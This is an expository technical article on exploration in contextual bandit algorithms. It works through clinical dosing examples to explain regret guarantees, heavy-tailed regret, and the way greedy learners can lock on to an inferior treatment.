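# Unsafe exploration in contextual bandits: why standard learners do not suit safety-critical settings

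## How a contextual bandit learner works and when it explores

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. In each round, a learning algorithm, or learner, receives some information about the current case, picks one of the available actions, and gets a numerical reward for it. It receives no information about what the other actions would have earned. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing a row of them can find out what each one pays only by playing it. Web companies use these learners to choose news stories and advertisements, but the oldest of the algorithms, Thompson sampling, began in 1933 as a way to allocate experimental effort in clinical trials (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*).

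In their survey of earlier work in *MixUCB*, Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) raise a common concern. They write that standard contextual bandit algorithms reach near-optimal regret in the long term but can take unsafe actions while they explore, and so "cannot be directly applied to safety-critical applications". They give the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident by trying unfamiliar manoeuvres, but consider the same kind of exploration acceptable and often useful in a recommendation system. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) raise the same concern about drug doses, where one unsafe decision can be catastrophic.

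The claim has three parts, which need different kinds of support. The part about regret is mathematical. Regret is the total expected reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action for each context, and theorems bound how fast it grows. The part about unsafe actions concerns individual rounds, so it depends on when a learner explores and which actions it tries. The conclusion is practical, and the word "directly" limits it to the algorithms as published, which can choose any available action. A version that needs a doctor's approval before each unfamiliar dose would not refute it.

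### The protocol

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) set out the steps in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, a paper about the front page of Yahoo!. With a patient in place of a reader, one round goes like this:

1. A context $x_t$ arrives: blood pressure, oxygen saturation, laboratory results.
2. The learner picks an action $a_t$ from those available, say one of three doses.
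3. The patient's response yields a reward $r_t$ for the dose given. The learner adds the triple $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$ to its data, updates its estimates and waits for the next patient.

To learn anything from one patient about another, the learner needs a model that connects them. The usual choice is linear:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_t, a] = \langle \phi(x_t, a), \theta^* \rangle$$

Here $\phi(x_t,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the patient and the dose together, and $\theta^*$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights, the same in every round. The learner only needs to estimate the weights well enough to choose a dose. One patient's outcome then changes the estimates for everyone who shares some features with that patient. Li and colleagues wanted this for news, where one teenager's click helps predict what other teenagers will click but helps very little with readers interested in retirement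 plans.

Dragazis and Pacchiano write a dosing version with a continuous action, a dose $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, and two outcomes per patient, benefit and toxicity. A known dose-response curve $g$ scales both:

$$R_t = g(\alpha_t)\,(\langle x_t, \theta^*\rangle + \text{noise}), \qquad C_t = g(\alpha_t)\,(\langle x_t, \mu^*\rangle + \text{noise})$$

In their example, a patient with high inflammatory markers stands to gain a lot from the drug but also has impaired kidneys, so given the toxicity weights $\mu^*$, a smaller dose is safer. The standard protocol has only the reward equation, so toxicity affects the learner's choices only to the extent that someone has included it in the reward.

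All of this assumes that some model in the chosen class correctly predicts the expected reward of every action in every context. The literature treats this assumption, which Su and colleagues call realizability, as routine. If the true response to a drug follows a curve that the features cannot represent, the guarantee on the confidence ranges below no longer holds.

### Feedback from one action only

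A bandit learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose, whereas a program that learns to label photographs sees the correct label after each attempt and so learns how every other answer would have scored. If a patient does moderately well on 20 mg, the data don't show how that patient would have done on 40 mg. A learner that never gives anybody 40 mg can't learn how well that dose works unless its model lets it extrapolate from other doses.

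A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated reward can get stuck on a bad one. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With no evidence yet, the learner estimates 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the 0.7 action in its first two rounds and succeeds both times. Its estimate for that action is now well above 0.5, so it picks the same action again. With more data the estimate approaches the true 0.7, which is still higher than the 0.5 it assigns to the other two. The learner can therefore keep picking the worst action indefinitely and never try the best. In their ten thousand simulated runs of this "greedy" rule, the learner does not always end up on the 0.9 action.

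So each choice has two uses, collecting reward now and collecting information for later, and an action that is good for one may be poor for the other. A large set of past data does not remove this conflict if it all comes from one policy. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of companies with years of records from their current strategy. The records may give a very good estimate of that strategy's reward but determine the weights $\theta^*$ only in a limited set of directions. The extreme case in Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model is a dose of zero, which is always safe but gives no information, so their estimator excludes those rounds.

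The difficulty is worse for harmful actions, since the missing information is how bad they are. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) frames the problem as a question: "how does one learn which actions are catastrophic without trying those actions directly?"

### Four rules for exploring

Suppose a learner must choose among three doses for the next patient. From earlier patients it has an estimated benefit for each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a range that the data still allow at some stated probability:

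- dose A: 0.70, plus or minus 0.05
- dose B: 0.60, plus or minus 0.25
- dose C: 0.40, plus or minus 0.20

The simplest of the standard rules is explore-then-commit. The learner tries every action $m$ times in a fixed rotation, then picks the one with the best average and uses it for all remaining rounds. This is close to how medicine already works, with a trial followed by a standard treatment, and Lattimore and Szepesvari (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, note that Anscombe analysed it for medical trials in 1963. The whole problem is the choice of $m$. For two actions whose expected rewards differ by $\Delta$, over $T$ rounds with noise of unit scale, their analysis gives

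$$m = \left\lceil \frac{4}{\Delta^2} \log\frac{T\Delta^2}{4} \right\rceil$$

With a thousand rounds and a difference of 0.5, the formula gives 67 tries of each action, so 67 people get the worse action before the learner commits. The formula depends on the difference $\Delta$, which nobody knows in advance. In the three-dose example, a learner that has finished exploring gives dose A.

Epsilon-greedy explores at random instead of on a fixed schedule. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the learner takes the action with the best current estimate, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the next patient gets dose A with probability 0.93, and doses B and C with probability 0.03 each. The learner tries dose C as often as dose B, even though there is almost nothing to learn from it, since dose C's most favourable value is 0.60 and dose A's least favourable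 is 0.65. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, the learner keeps exploring at the same rate however much data it has. Designers can shrink $\varepsilon$ over time, and in the theoretical versions they do.

LinUCB and its close relative OFUL, the algorithms that Su and colleagues build on, follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner chooses the action with the highest upper bound, which is the highest value still consistent with the data. The upper bounds are 0.75 for dose A, 0.85 for dose B and 0.60 for dose C, so the next patient gets dose B. Dose B's estimated value is 0.10 lower than dose A's, and its true value may be as low as 0.35, half of dose A's estimated value. The learner ignores this lower bound when it chooses a dose.

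The ranges come from a confidence set, which is the collection of weight vectors $\theta$ that remain plausible given the data. The construction most papers now use is the one that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári gave in 2011 in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. The learner fits an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ by regularised least squares and keeps every $\theta$ close enough to it:

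$$C_t = \left\{ \theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le R\sqrt{d \log\frac{1 + tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S \right\}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s \le t} \phi_s \phi_s^\top$$

Here $R$ is the scale of the noise, $L$ bounds the length of the feature vectors, $S$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$, $\lambda$ is the regularisation constant and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The matrix $V_t$ is built from the feature vectors $\phi_s$ of the actions taken so far, and the norm $\|v\|_{V} = \sqrt{v^\top V v}$ with $V = V_t$ measures distance from $\hat\theta_t$. Small deviations have a large norm in directions where the learner has plenty of data, so the set is narrow in those directions and wide where data is scarce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true weights in all rounds simultaneously.

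Write $\beta_t$ for the right-hand side of the inequality. The ceiling for an action with features $\phi$ is then

$$\langle \phi, \hat\theta_t \rangle + \beta_t \sqrt{\phi^\top V_t^{-1} \phi}$$

that is, the current estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, has the same form with a separate matrix for each action and a constant $\alpha$ in place of $\beta_t$.

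That constant deserves some suspicion in a medical setting, although its flaws hardly matter for news clicks. Li and colleagues derive a value for it (about 2.4 for a 95% range), but note that this may be needlessly large and that tuning it can raise total reward. Their derivation also treats the observations as independent, which is wrong because the learner's past outcomes affect which actions it tries next. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list this among the mistakes they set out to correct. A tuned LinUCB therefore has a range around each estimate, but that range can't be relied on to contain the true expected reward 95% of the time.

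Thompson sampling chooses actions by random sampling instead of an upper confidence bound. The learner holds a probability distribution over the possible rewards, draws one sample from it, and takes the action that would be best if the sample were true. Each action's chance of selection therefore equals the learner's current probability that it is the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two actions have been tried a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has succeeded twice in five tries. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never tries the second action, which is almost certainly inferior, but regularly tries the third, which might be the best. In the linear contextual case, the learner can draw a weight vector from a bell-shaped distribution centred on $\hat\theta$, with a spread set by the same inverse matrix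 that produces the LinUCB bonus. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave the first theoretical guarantees for the contextual version.

If the ranges in the dose example stand for two standard deviations of a normal distribution, the rules treat the same next patient very differently:

| Rule | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, after committing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
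| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| Thompson sampling | 78% | 22% | under 1% |
| Optimism | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All four rules use the same data. The optimistic rule is the most mathematically elegant, and it is the only one certain to explore when treating this patient.

### When the exploration happens

Su and colleagues describe algorithms taking unsafe actions during their "exploration phases". Taken literally, the phrase fits only explore-then-commit, which explores up to an identifiable round and then exploits what it has learned. Some contextual algorithms repeat this cycle in successive blocks. Under the other rules, exploration has no set end.

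Continuing the dose example shows how exploration quickly becomes rarer but never quite ends. Suppose each dose's range is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ patients have received it, which fits the numbers above if 400 earlier patients had dose A, 16 had dose B and 25 had dose C. Suppose also that dose B's true benefit is 0.35 and every further outcome exactly equals its dose's average. The optimistic learner gives dose B to the next six patients. By then dose B's estimate has dropped to 0.53 and its ceiling to 0.745, just under dose A's 0.75, so the learner switches to dose A. But each patient on dose A narrows that dose's range and lowers its ceiling. After about 94 of them, the ceiling falls below 0.745 and one more patient gets dose B. The next patient to get it comes about 460 patients later.

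Optimistic learners take longer to abandon a slightly bad action than a very bad one. If dose B's true benefit is 0.60, as estimated, only the shrinking range leads the learner away from it, and 29 patients in a row receive it before the learner goes back to dose A. This behavior is sensible when losses add up across patients, but it does not protect the six patients who receive dose B when it is very bad.

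Kazerouni and colleagues observe that online learners offer no guarantee about their performance while they learn, "especially at the very beginning", when they explore most. When the setting and the available actions are fixed, exploration is concentrated in this early period. Russo and colleagues confirm that the frequency of exploratory actions under Thompson sampling falls to zero as the learner identifies the best action. Contexts complicate this because the exploration bonus depends on the patient as well as on the amount of data.

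Suppose LinUCB uses two features, a constant 1 and an indicator for kidney impairment, with $\alpha = 1$. The learner has given one dose to 100 patients, all with healthy kidneys. The dose's bonus for another such patient is $\sqrt{1/101}$, about 0.10. For the first patient with impaired kidneys, it is $\sqrt{1/101 + 1}$, about 1.00. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that bonus is as large as the whole range, so the learner has effectively no information about how the dose will work for this patient. If the other doses also went only to healthy patients, their bonuses are at least 1 too, and any dose the learner picks is an experiment. After ten impaired patients have received the same dose, its bonus for that group is still about 0.30.

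*OLIVIA* (2026), which uses LinUCB to select actions for language-model agents, describes the exploration bonus as proportional to the width of the confidence interval "in the direction of the current context". Epsilon-greedy instead experiments at the same rate on unusual and typical patients, and otherwise applies its current best estimate, however little data it has for that kind of patient. Explore-then-commit stops experimenting once it commits and always applies its estimate. Neither is obviously safer than LinUCB, because a dose chosen as the best estimate for a patient unlike any in the data can do as much harm as a deliberate experiment, and neither algorithm flags the risk.

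New actions lead to exploration just as new patients do. LinUCB starts each new action with no data and the widest possible bonus, which Li and colleagues wanted because editors add and remove news stories all day. If a hospital adds a drug in the third year of operation, the learner starts exploring again to learn about that drug. When conditions change over time, as when a bacterium acquires resistance, Russo and colleagues advise that the learner should never stop exploring. They describe versions of Thompson sampling that keep exploring by discounting or discarding old observations.

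Someone who supervised such a system closely for only the first few hundred patients would therefore catch most of the experiments but miss those on people with rare conditions who arrive later. The learner can at least identify these cases in advance, because the width of the range is known before it acts. Su and colleagues use that width to decide when their algorithm should call in a human expert.

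## What a near-optimal regret guarantee promises

In the linear model, regret has an exact formula. Write $a_t^*$ for the action with the highest expected reward in context $x_t$, the one that somebody who knew the true weights $\theta^*$ would choose. After $T$ rounds the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \langle \phi(x_t,a_t^*),\theta^*\rangle - \langle \phi(x_t,a_t),\theta^*\rangle \Big)$$

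Regret compares the learner's doses with the best dose for each patient, which is a more demanding standard than the best single dose for everybody. The comparison uses expected rewards, so a bad response to the right dose adds nothing to the regret, and a recovery on the wrong dose does not reduce the regret from that choice. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) puts the sum of the noise over all rounds in a separate term. With 10,000 patients and noise of standard deviation 0.5, that sum has a standard deviation of 50, whatever the learner does.

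In the earlier example, dose A's true benefit is 0.70 and dose B's is 0.35, so each patient given dose B adds 0.35 to the regret. The optimistic learner's regret is 2.1 after the first six patients. It then returns to dose B twice, which raises its regret to 2.45 after about a hundred patients and 2.8 after about 560. Over that stretch, the average loss per patient falls from 0.35 to 0.005. Theorists call this growth sublinear, meaning that $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

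Epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ fails this test. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and with true benefits of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, it loses about 0.013 in benefit per patient for as long as it runs. Explore-then-commit passes, but its worst-case regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. The optimistic rules and Thompson sampling can reduce this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. At a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

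### Where the square root comes from

For linear models, the bound follows from the confidence set in a few steps if the set contains the true weights in every round.

1. The best action's ceiling is at least as high as its true value. The learner chose the action with the highest ceiling, so the chosen action's ceiling is at least that high too.
2. The loss in the round is therefore no more than the distance from the chosen action's ceiling down to its floor, which is $2\beta_t\sqrt{\phi_t^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}\phi_t}$.
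3. Taking an uncertain action produces data in exactly the direction where data was scarce, so the learner can't remain uncertain indefinitely. Kazerouni and colleagues use a lemma that makes this precise: $\sum_{t \le T} \min(1, \phi_t^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}\phi_t) \le 2d\log(1 + TL^2/(\lambda d))$.
4. The sum of $T$ numbers is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Applied to the losses, this gives a total of about $\beta_T\sqrt{dT}$, and since $\beta_T$ itself grows like $\sqrt{d}$, the regret is at most about $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

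Step 3 limits the learner's total uncertainty over the whole run. With ten features and the constants $L$ and $\lambda$ equal to 1, that total can't exceed 184 over 100,000 rounds. With noise of 0.5 and a 5% failure probability, this limit still allows about 26,000 rounds in which the range around the chosen action's estimated reward is plus or minus 0.5 or wider. The argument doesn't determine which rounds those are.

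No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because small differences take a long time to detect. To tell apart two treatments whose average results differ by $\Delta$, with noise of unit scale, a learner needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ patients. It can detect a large difference early, and a tiny one does little harm per patient. Worst-case regret occurs in between, when the difference is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $T$ patients are barely enough to detect it. With 10,000 patients, that difference is about 0.01, and a learner that can't identify the better treatment may have a total regret of up to 100.

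With $d$ features there can be $d$ such questions at once, each with a signal too weak to settle it in $T$ rounds and each adding about $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret. Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved the corresponding lower bound for linear models in 2008. If the set of available actions is rich enough, then for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

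### What "near-optimal" compares

A regret guarantee is near-optimal if it grows at close to the slowest rate that any algorithm could guarantee. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu call an algorithm worst-case optimal if its regret on the hardest problem grows no faster than $T^{1/2+\beta}$ for every $\beta > 0$. Their definition deliberately ignores logarithmic factors and the number of actions.

The term "near-optimal" also ignores constants, which can be large. For ten features and 100,000 rounds, $d\sqrt{T}$ is about 3,160. The proven upper bound on regret for optimistic learners at the same settings is about 72,000, or 23 times as much, and those learners still count as near-optimal. The term compares a learner with other algorithms that start with equally little information, not with standard care, so a learner can have near-optimal regret and still do worse than the doctors it replaces for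 a long time.

### When regret grows only logarithmically

Regret can grow more slowly if the best action beats the next best by a fixed margin. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) gives the typical growth in bandits without contexts for Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule, the version of optimism for that setting. When rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/\log T$ settles at the sum of $2/\Delta$ over the inferior actions, where $\Delta$ is the margin by which the best action beats each one. With one inferior dose and a margin of 0.35, the loss is about 39 after a thousand patients and 79 after a million. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem can beat logarithmic growth.

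A similar result holds for linear models. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) credits Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with showing that suitably tuned optimistic learners have expected regret of order $\log^2 T$ if the margin $\Delta$ holds for every context that arrives.

This condition is hard to meet in medicine. Where age and kidney function vary continuously, some patients will be close to the point where two doses work equally well, so their margin is nearly zero. If the dose itself is continuous, as in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, other doses can be arbitrarily close to the best one, so the margin is exactly zero. The designer of such a system then has only the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee, unless some other assumption about the patients replaces the margin.

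### How long the long run is

For the linear case, one can work out how long the "long term" in Su and colleagues' claim is. The bound that Kazerouni and colleagues take over from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, in the symbols used earlier, is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 4\sqrt{Td\log\left(\lambda + \tfrac{TL}{d}\right)}\left[S\sqrt{\lambda} + R\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + d\log\left(1 + \tfrac{TL}{\lambda d}\right)}\right]$$

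With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret bound holds at every $T$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret grows by at most 1 per round, so the bound is informative only once it drops below $T$. As an example, we can take ten features, noise $R = 0.5$ and failure probability $\delta = 0.05$, and set the other constants to 1.

| Rounds | Limit on total loss | Limit on average loss per round |
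|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4,000 | none (the limit exceeds 1) |
| 10,000 | about 17,700 | none (the limit exceeds 1) |
| 100,000 | about 72,300 | 0.72 |
| 1 million | about 279,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 million | about 1,040,000 | 0.10 |

The bound falls below $T$ at about 44,300 rounds. Until then, a learner that gave every patient the worst possible dose would still satisfy the guarantee. The permitted average loss falls below 0.05 only after more than 50 million rounds. With two features instead of ten, the bound falls below $T$ after about 2,400 rounds, but a clinical model with only two features would leave out most of what a doctor looks at.

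These are worst-case limits, and real learners usually stay far below them. Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 rounds with two actions of average reward 0.2 and 0.8 and noise of standard deviation 1. A learner that always took the better action would collect 400 on average. The upper-confidence-bound rule averaged between 350 and 390, depending on how strongly it explored, a loss of 10 to 50. When the same setting is written as a linear problem with one feature per action, the theoretical limit on the loss is about 1,500, although even the worst possible learner could lose only 300. So the practical case for these learners rests on simulations and trials, and the worst-case theorem adds nothing to it for runs of a few hundred or a few thousand patients.

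Lowering the failure probability $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million raises the average loss that the bound allows at 100,000 rounds only from 0.72 to 0.79. But $\delta$ is an input to the algorithm and determines the width of its confidence set, so a learner built for 5% has no guarantee at one in a million. The theorem also does not bound the loss in the 5% of runs in which the true weights fall outside the set.

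### Runs that go badly wrong

Expected regret averages over many hypothetical runs of a learner, but a hospital that deploys the learner gets only one run. Two learners with the same expected regret can differ greatly in how their losses are spread across runs.

*Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting* (Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster, 2019), motivated by small clinical trials, gives a simple example. One treatment always yields 0.4, and the other yields a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the second is better on average, at 0.5. An existing algorithm called BESA compares the treatments on equal numbers of observations. If the better treatment scores below 0.4 on its first try, it loses that comparison and every later one, because it is never tried again. This happens in 40% of runs, and every later patient in those runs gets the worse treatment. In the paper's simulations,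 BESA's regret grew almost in proportion to $T$. The paper's fix is to force at least $\log t$ tries of each treatment by round $t$.

Optimistic learners are less brittle, because their bonus for a neglected action slowly grows until they try it again. They still have a version of the problem, and Fan and Glynn worked out how often it occurs. They consider "optimized" algorithms, those whose expected regret attains the lowest logarithmic rate possible, including the constant in front. For a wide class of reward distributions that includes the normal, they prove that

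$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Reg}(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ anywhere from a small power of $T$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$. The sign $\approx$ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1, so the result determines how fast the probability falls and leaves out constants. A loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. With a normal distribution, by contrast, the chance of a loss far out in the tail drops by many orders of magnitude when the loss doubles.

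The cause is early bad luck with the best action. Suppose there are two treatments with average results $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ and noise of variance 1, and the first few patients on the better treatment do so poorly that their average is $m$, below $\mu_2$. The learner tries that treatment about $n = 2\log T/(\mu_2 - m)^2$ times and then leaves it alone for nearly all of the $T$ rounds. The probability of so poor a start is roughly

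$$e^{-n(\mu_1-m)^2/2} = T^{-\left(\frac{\mu_1-m}{\mu_2-m}\right)^2}$$

With $\mu_1 = 0.7$, $\mu_2 = 0.6$ and 10,000 patients, a mildly poor start, averaging 0.1, would have to last for about 74 patients, which has a probability of about two in a million. A terrible start, averaging −1.4, would have to last for only about five patients, which has a probability of about one in 26,000. As the start gets worse, it has to last for fewer patients, and its probability, written as a power of the total number of patients, has an exponent that approaches −1. This produces the $1/x$.

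The opposite error, overrating the worse treatment, is much less likely to last. Every patient who gets that treatment adds to the evidence about it, so the error would persist only if thousands of patients did unusually well. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the learner's estimates of the inferior actions are almost certainly accurate. A supervisor who checked whether patients were responding to the current treatment as predicted would therefore find nothing wrong. The error is in the estimate for the treatment that the learner has stopped giving, which is based on a small, old sample.

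If a learner has logarithmic expected regret, the probability that it loses a fixed fraction of $T$ must be below about $(\log T)/T$, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above the logarithmic rate. Optimized algorithms come close to this limit. Their average regret grows like $\log T$, but Fan and Glynn show that their mean squared regret grows roughly like $T$, so the standard deviation grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

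Yes/no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, make the tail somewhat lighter. For recovery rates of 50% and 40%, the probability of a loss above $x$ falls like $x^{-1.36}$, approaching $1/x$ as the two rates get closer. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the theory to learners that assume little more than that rewards stay within known limits. They found that this class lacks the property that forces the $1/x$ tail in every problem. Their upper bound on the tail exactly matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound when rewards can take only finitely many values, as most clinical scores do. They note that a rare bad run in a clinical trial could expose many patients to an inferior treatment.

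Wrong assumptions about the noise can make large losses more likely. If an optimized algorithm assumes variance 1 and the true variance is 2, the probability of losing a fixed fraction of $T$ falls only like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and expected regret grows at least like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect even when the variance is right. Either problem could easily occur in a hospital, where patients vary more than a designer expects and outbreaks or staffing problems affect many of them at once.

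### Trading average loss for rarer disasters

Heavy tails also occur in algorithms that are not tuned to achieve the best possible constant. In 2022 Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved that a learner whose expected regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every fixed problem can't have a light tail. They call a tail light if the probability of losing a fixed fraction of $T$ shrinks exponentially in some power of $T$. The theorem covers the standard upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling. In their simulation, average rewards were good, but a visible share of the 5,000 runs ended with a total reward near 100, which is what a learner gets if it almost always takes the worse action. This was most common at the lowest exploration settings, which should worry anyone who lowers LinUCB's constant to raise average reward, as Li and colleagues suggest for news recommendation.

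The same paper shows that a small change lets a learner keep the $\sqrt{T}$ worst-case guarantee and still have a light tail. The usual bonus for an action with $n$ tries is proportional to $\sqrt{(\log T)/n}$, and the new one is proportional to $\sqrt{T\log T}/n$, which is $\sqrt{T/n}$ times as wide. With 500 rounds and five tries, it is ten times as wide. The probability of losing a fixed fraction of $T$ then falls like $e^{-c\sqrt{T}}$ for some constant $c$, and no algorithm with the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee can improve on that rate. In the two-action simulation, the new rule at its best setting averaged 393, compared with 390 for the standard rule at its best, and had almost no runs near 100.

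The drawback is more exploration at the start. For a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, the new rule switches back and forth between the two actions however bad one of them looks. Because it tries both treatments on early patients, it is much less likely to abandon the best one permanently. With four actions and the strongest exploration setting, it averaged 310, against 369 for the standard rule.

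Fan and Glynn propose the milder remedy of increasing exploration by a factor of $1+b$. This changes the tail of the regret distribution from $1/x$ to $1/x^{1+b}$ or better, and multiplies expected regret by $1+b$. Doubling exploration therefore doubles expected regret, lowers the probability of losing a tenth of the possible reward to about $1/T^2$, and protects against noise with up to twice the assumed variance.

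Knowing the number of patients, $T$, in advance also helps. Simchi-Levi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a learner given $T$ can get a lighter tail on fixed problems than one without it. A trial with fixed enrolment has this advantage, unlike a dosing system that a hospital runs indefinitely.

Most of these theorems concern bandits without contexts. For standard linear learners with $\log^2 T$ regret, Simchi-Levi and colleagues write only that one can expect heavy tails, without proving it separately. Their earlier theorem does cover some linear problems, because a choice between two treatments without contexts is a linear problem with two features. They also prove that a modified bonus gives linear learners a light tail, but the bound on expected regret is then larger than the standard one by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}\log T$, or about 36 for ten features and 100,000 rounds.

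## Whether a learner can avoid exploring

The remedies for disastrous runs all add exploration, but a hospital may want a learner that never experiments and gives each patient the treatment with the best current estimate. If such a learner could match the results of standard learners, unsafe exploration would be a fault of particular algorithms, and a better design would remove it.

### The minimum number of tries

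The logarithmic limit that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 comes from a limit on something more concrete than regret, namely the number of times a learner must take each inferior action. Their theorem concerns bandits without contexts and learners that do well on every problem, in the sense that regret always grows more slowly than any power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the result in this form: as $T$ grows, such a learner must take an inferior action $a$ at least

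$$\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{KL}(P_a, P_{\text{best}})}$$

times, where $P_a$ and $P_{\text{best}}$ are the reward distributions of that action and of the best one.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how fast data from one distribution rule out another. For a yes/no outcome with probability $p$ under the first distribution and $q$ under the second,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

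Suppose five of ten patients survive. This result has a probability of 24.6% if the true survival rate is 0.5, and 0.15% if it is 0.9. The first probability is about 165 times the second, or $e^{10 \times 0.51}$, where 0.51 is $\mathrm{KL}(0.5, 0.9)$. On a logarithmic scale, each patient therefore adds 0.51 units of evidence against the higher rate on average.

The proof compares two hospitals that look the same to the learner at the start.

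1. In the first hospital, treatment A saves 90% of patients and treatment B saves 50%. The learner gives B to $n$ patients and then drops it.
2. In the second hospital, A is the same but B saves slightly more than 90%. A learner that does well on every problem must give B to nearly everybody there. Dropping it early would cost a fixed share of $T$, so the learner can afford to do so only with a probability of roughly $1/T$.
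3. Only the outcomes of B can reveal which hospital this is. After $n$ patients, results typical of the first hospital are less likely in the second by a factor of about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$.
4. The learner almost always drops B in the first hospital, so it drops B in the second with a probability of about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For this to be as small as $1/T$, $n$ must be at least $\log T/\mathrm{KL}$.

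With 100,000 patients, $\log T$ is 11.5. If the two treatments' survival rates are 0.9 and 0.5, the formula gives about 23 patients on the worse treatment and about nine more deaths than if those patients had received the better one. If the rates are 0.90 and 0.85, the divergence is 0.012, and the formula gives about 940 patients and 47 extra deaths.

These numbers are small beside 100,000, which is the best argument for bandits. Splitting the patients evenly in the second example would put 50,000 of them on the worse treatment and cause 2,500 extra deaths. But the bound is asymptotic, so at 100,000 patients it indicates only the scale of the problem, and an actual learner can fall above or below it. Fan and Glynn found the heavy tails described above in learners tuned to reach the bound exactly.

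Tuning can't reduce the 23 patients to zero when the theorem's two conditions hold: the learner has to do well on every problem, and it learns about a treatment only by giving it. Greedy learners don't meet the first condition. Learners that use records, or data from other patients through a shared model, don't meet the second, because they also get information about a treatment from other sources.

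### How a greedy learner locks on to the wrong action

In the example with three actions, two early successes were enough to keep a greedy learner on the worst one. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) repeat a simpler classic case in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Two treatments have each been given to one patient. The patient on the better treatment died and the patient on the worse one survived, so the average survival rates are 0 and 1. The worse treatment's average can fall towards its true value but never reaches 0, so the learner never tries the better treatment again.

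With survival rates of 0.9 and 0.5, this start has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. In those runs, almost all of the 100,000 patients get the worse treatment, which leads to about 40,000 extra deaths. The average over all runs is 2,000 extra deaths, compared with nine from the formula above. With rates of 0.90 and 0.85, the bad start has a probability of 8.5% and the average is at least 425 extra deaths, compared with 47 from the formula. Starting with more patients per treatment makes the failure rarer, but *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that it still happens with substantial probability.

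Slivkins and colleagues also worked out exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior action, for any problem with finitely many possible reward models. This requires a decoy, which is a wrong model that recommends an inferior action and correctly predicts that action's average reward. Suppose treatment A saves 90% of patients and B saves 50%, but the learner's model puts A at 30% and B at 50%. The learner gives B and half the patients survive, as the model predicts, so treating more patients with B will never correct the estimate for A. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one observation per action has a positive probability of staying on the decoy forever, and that if none exists, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically.

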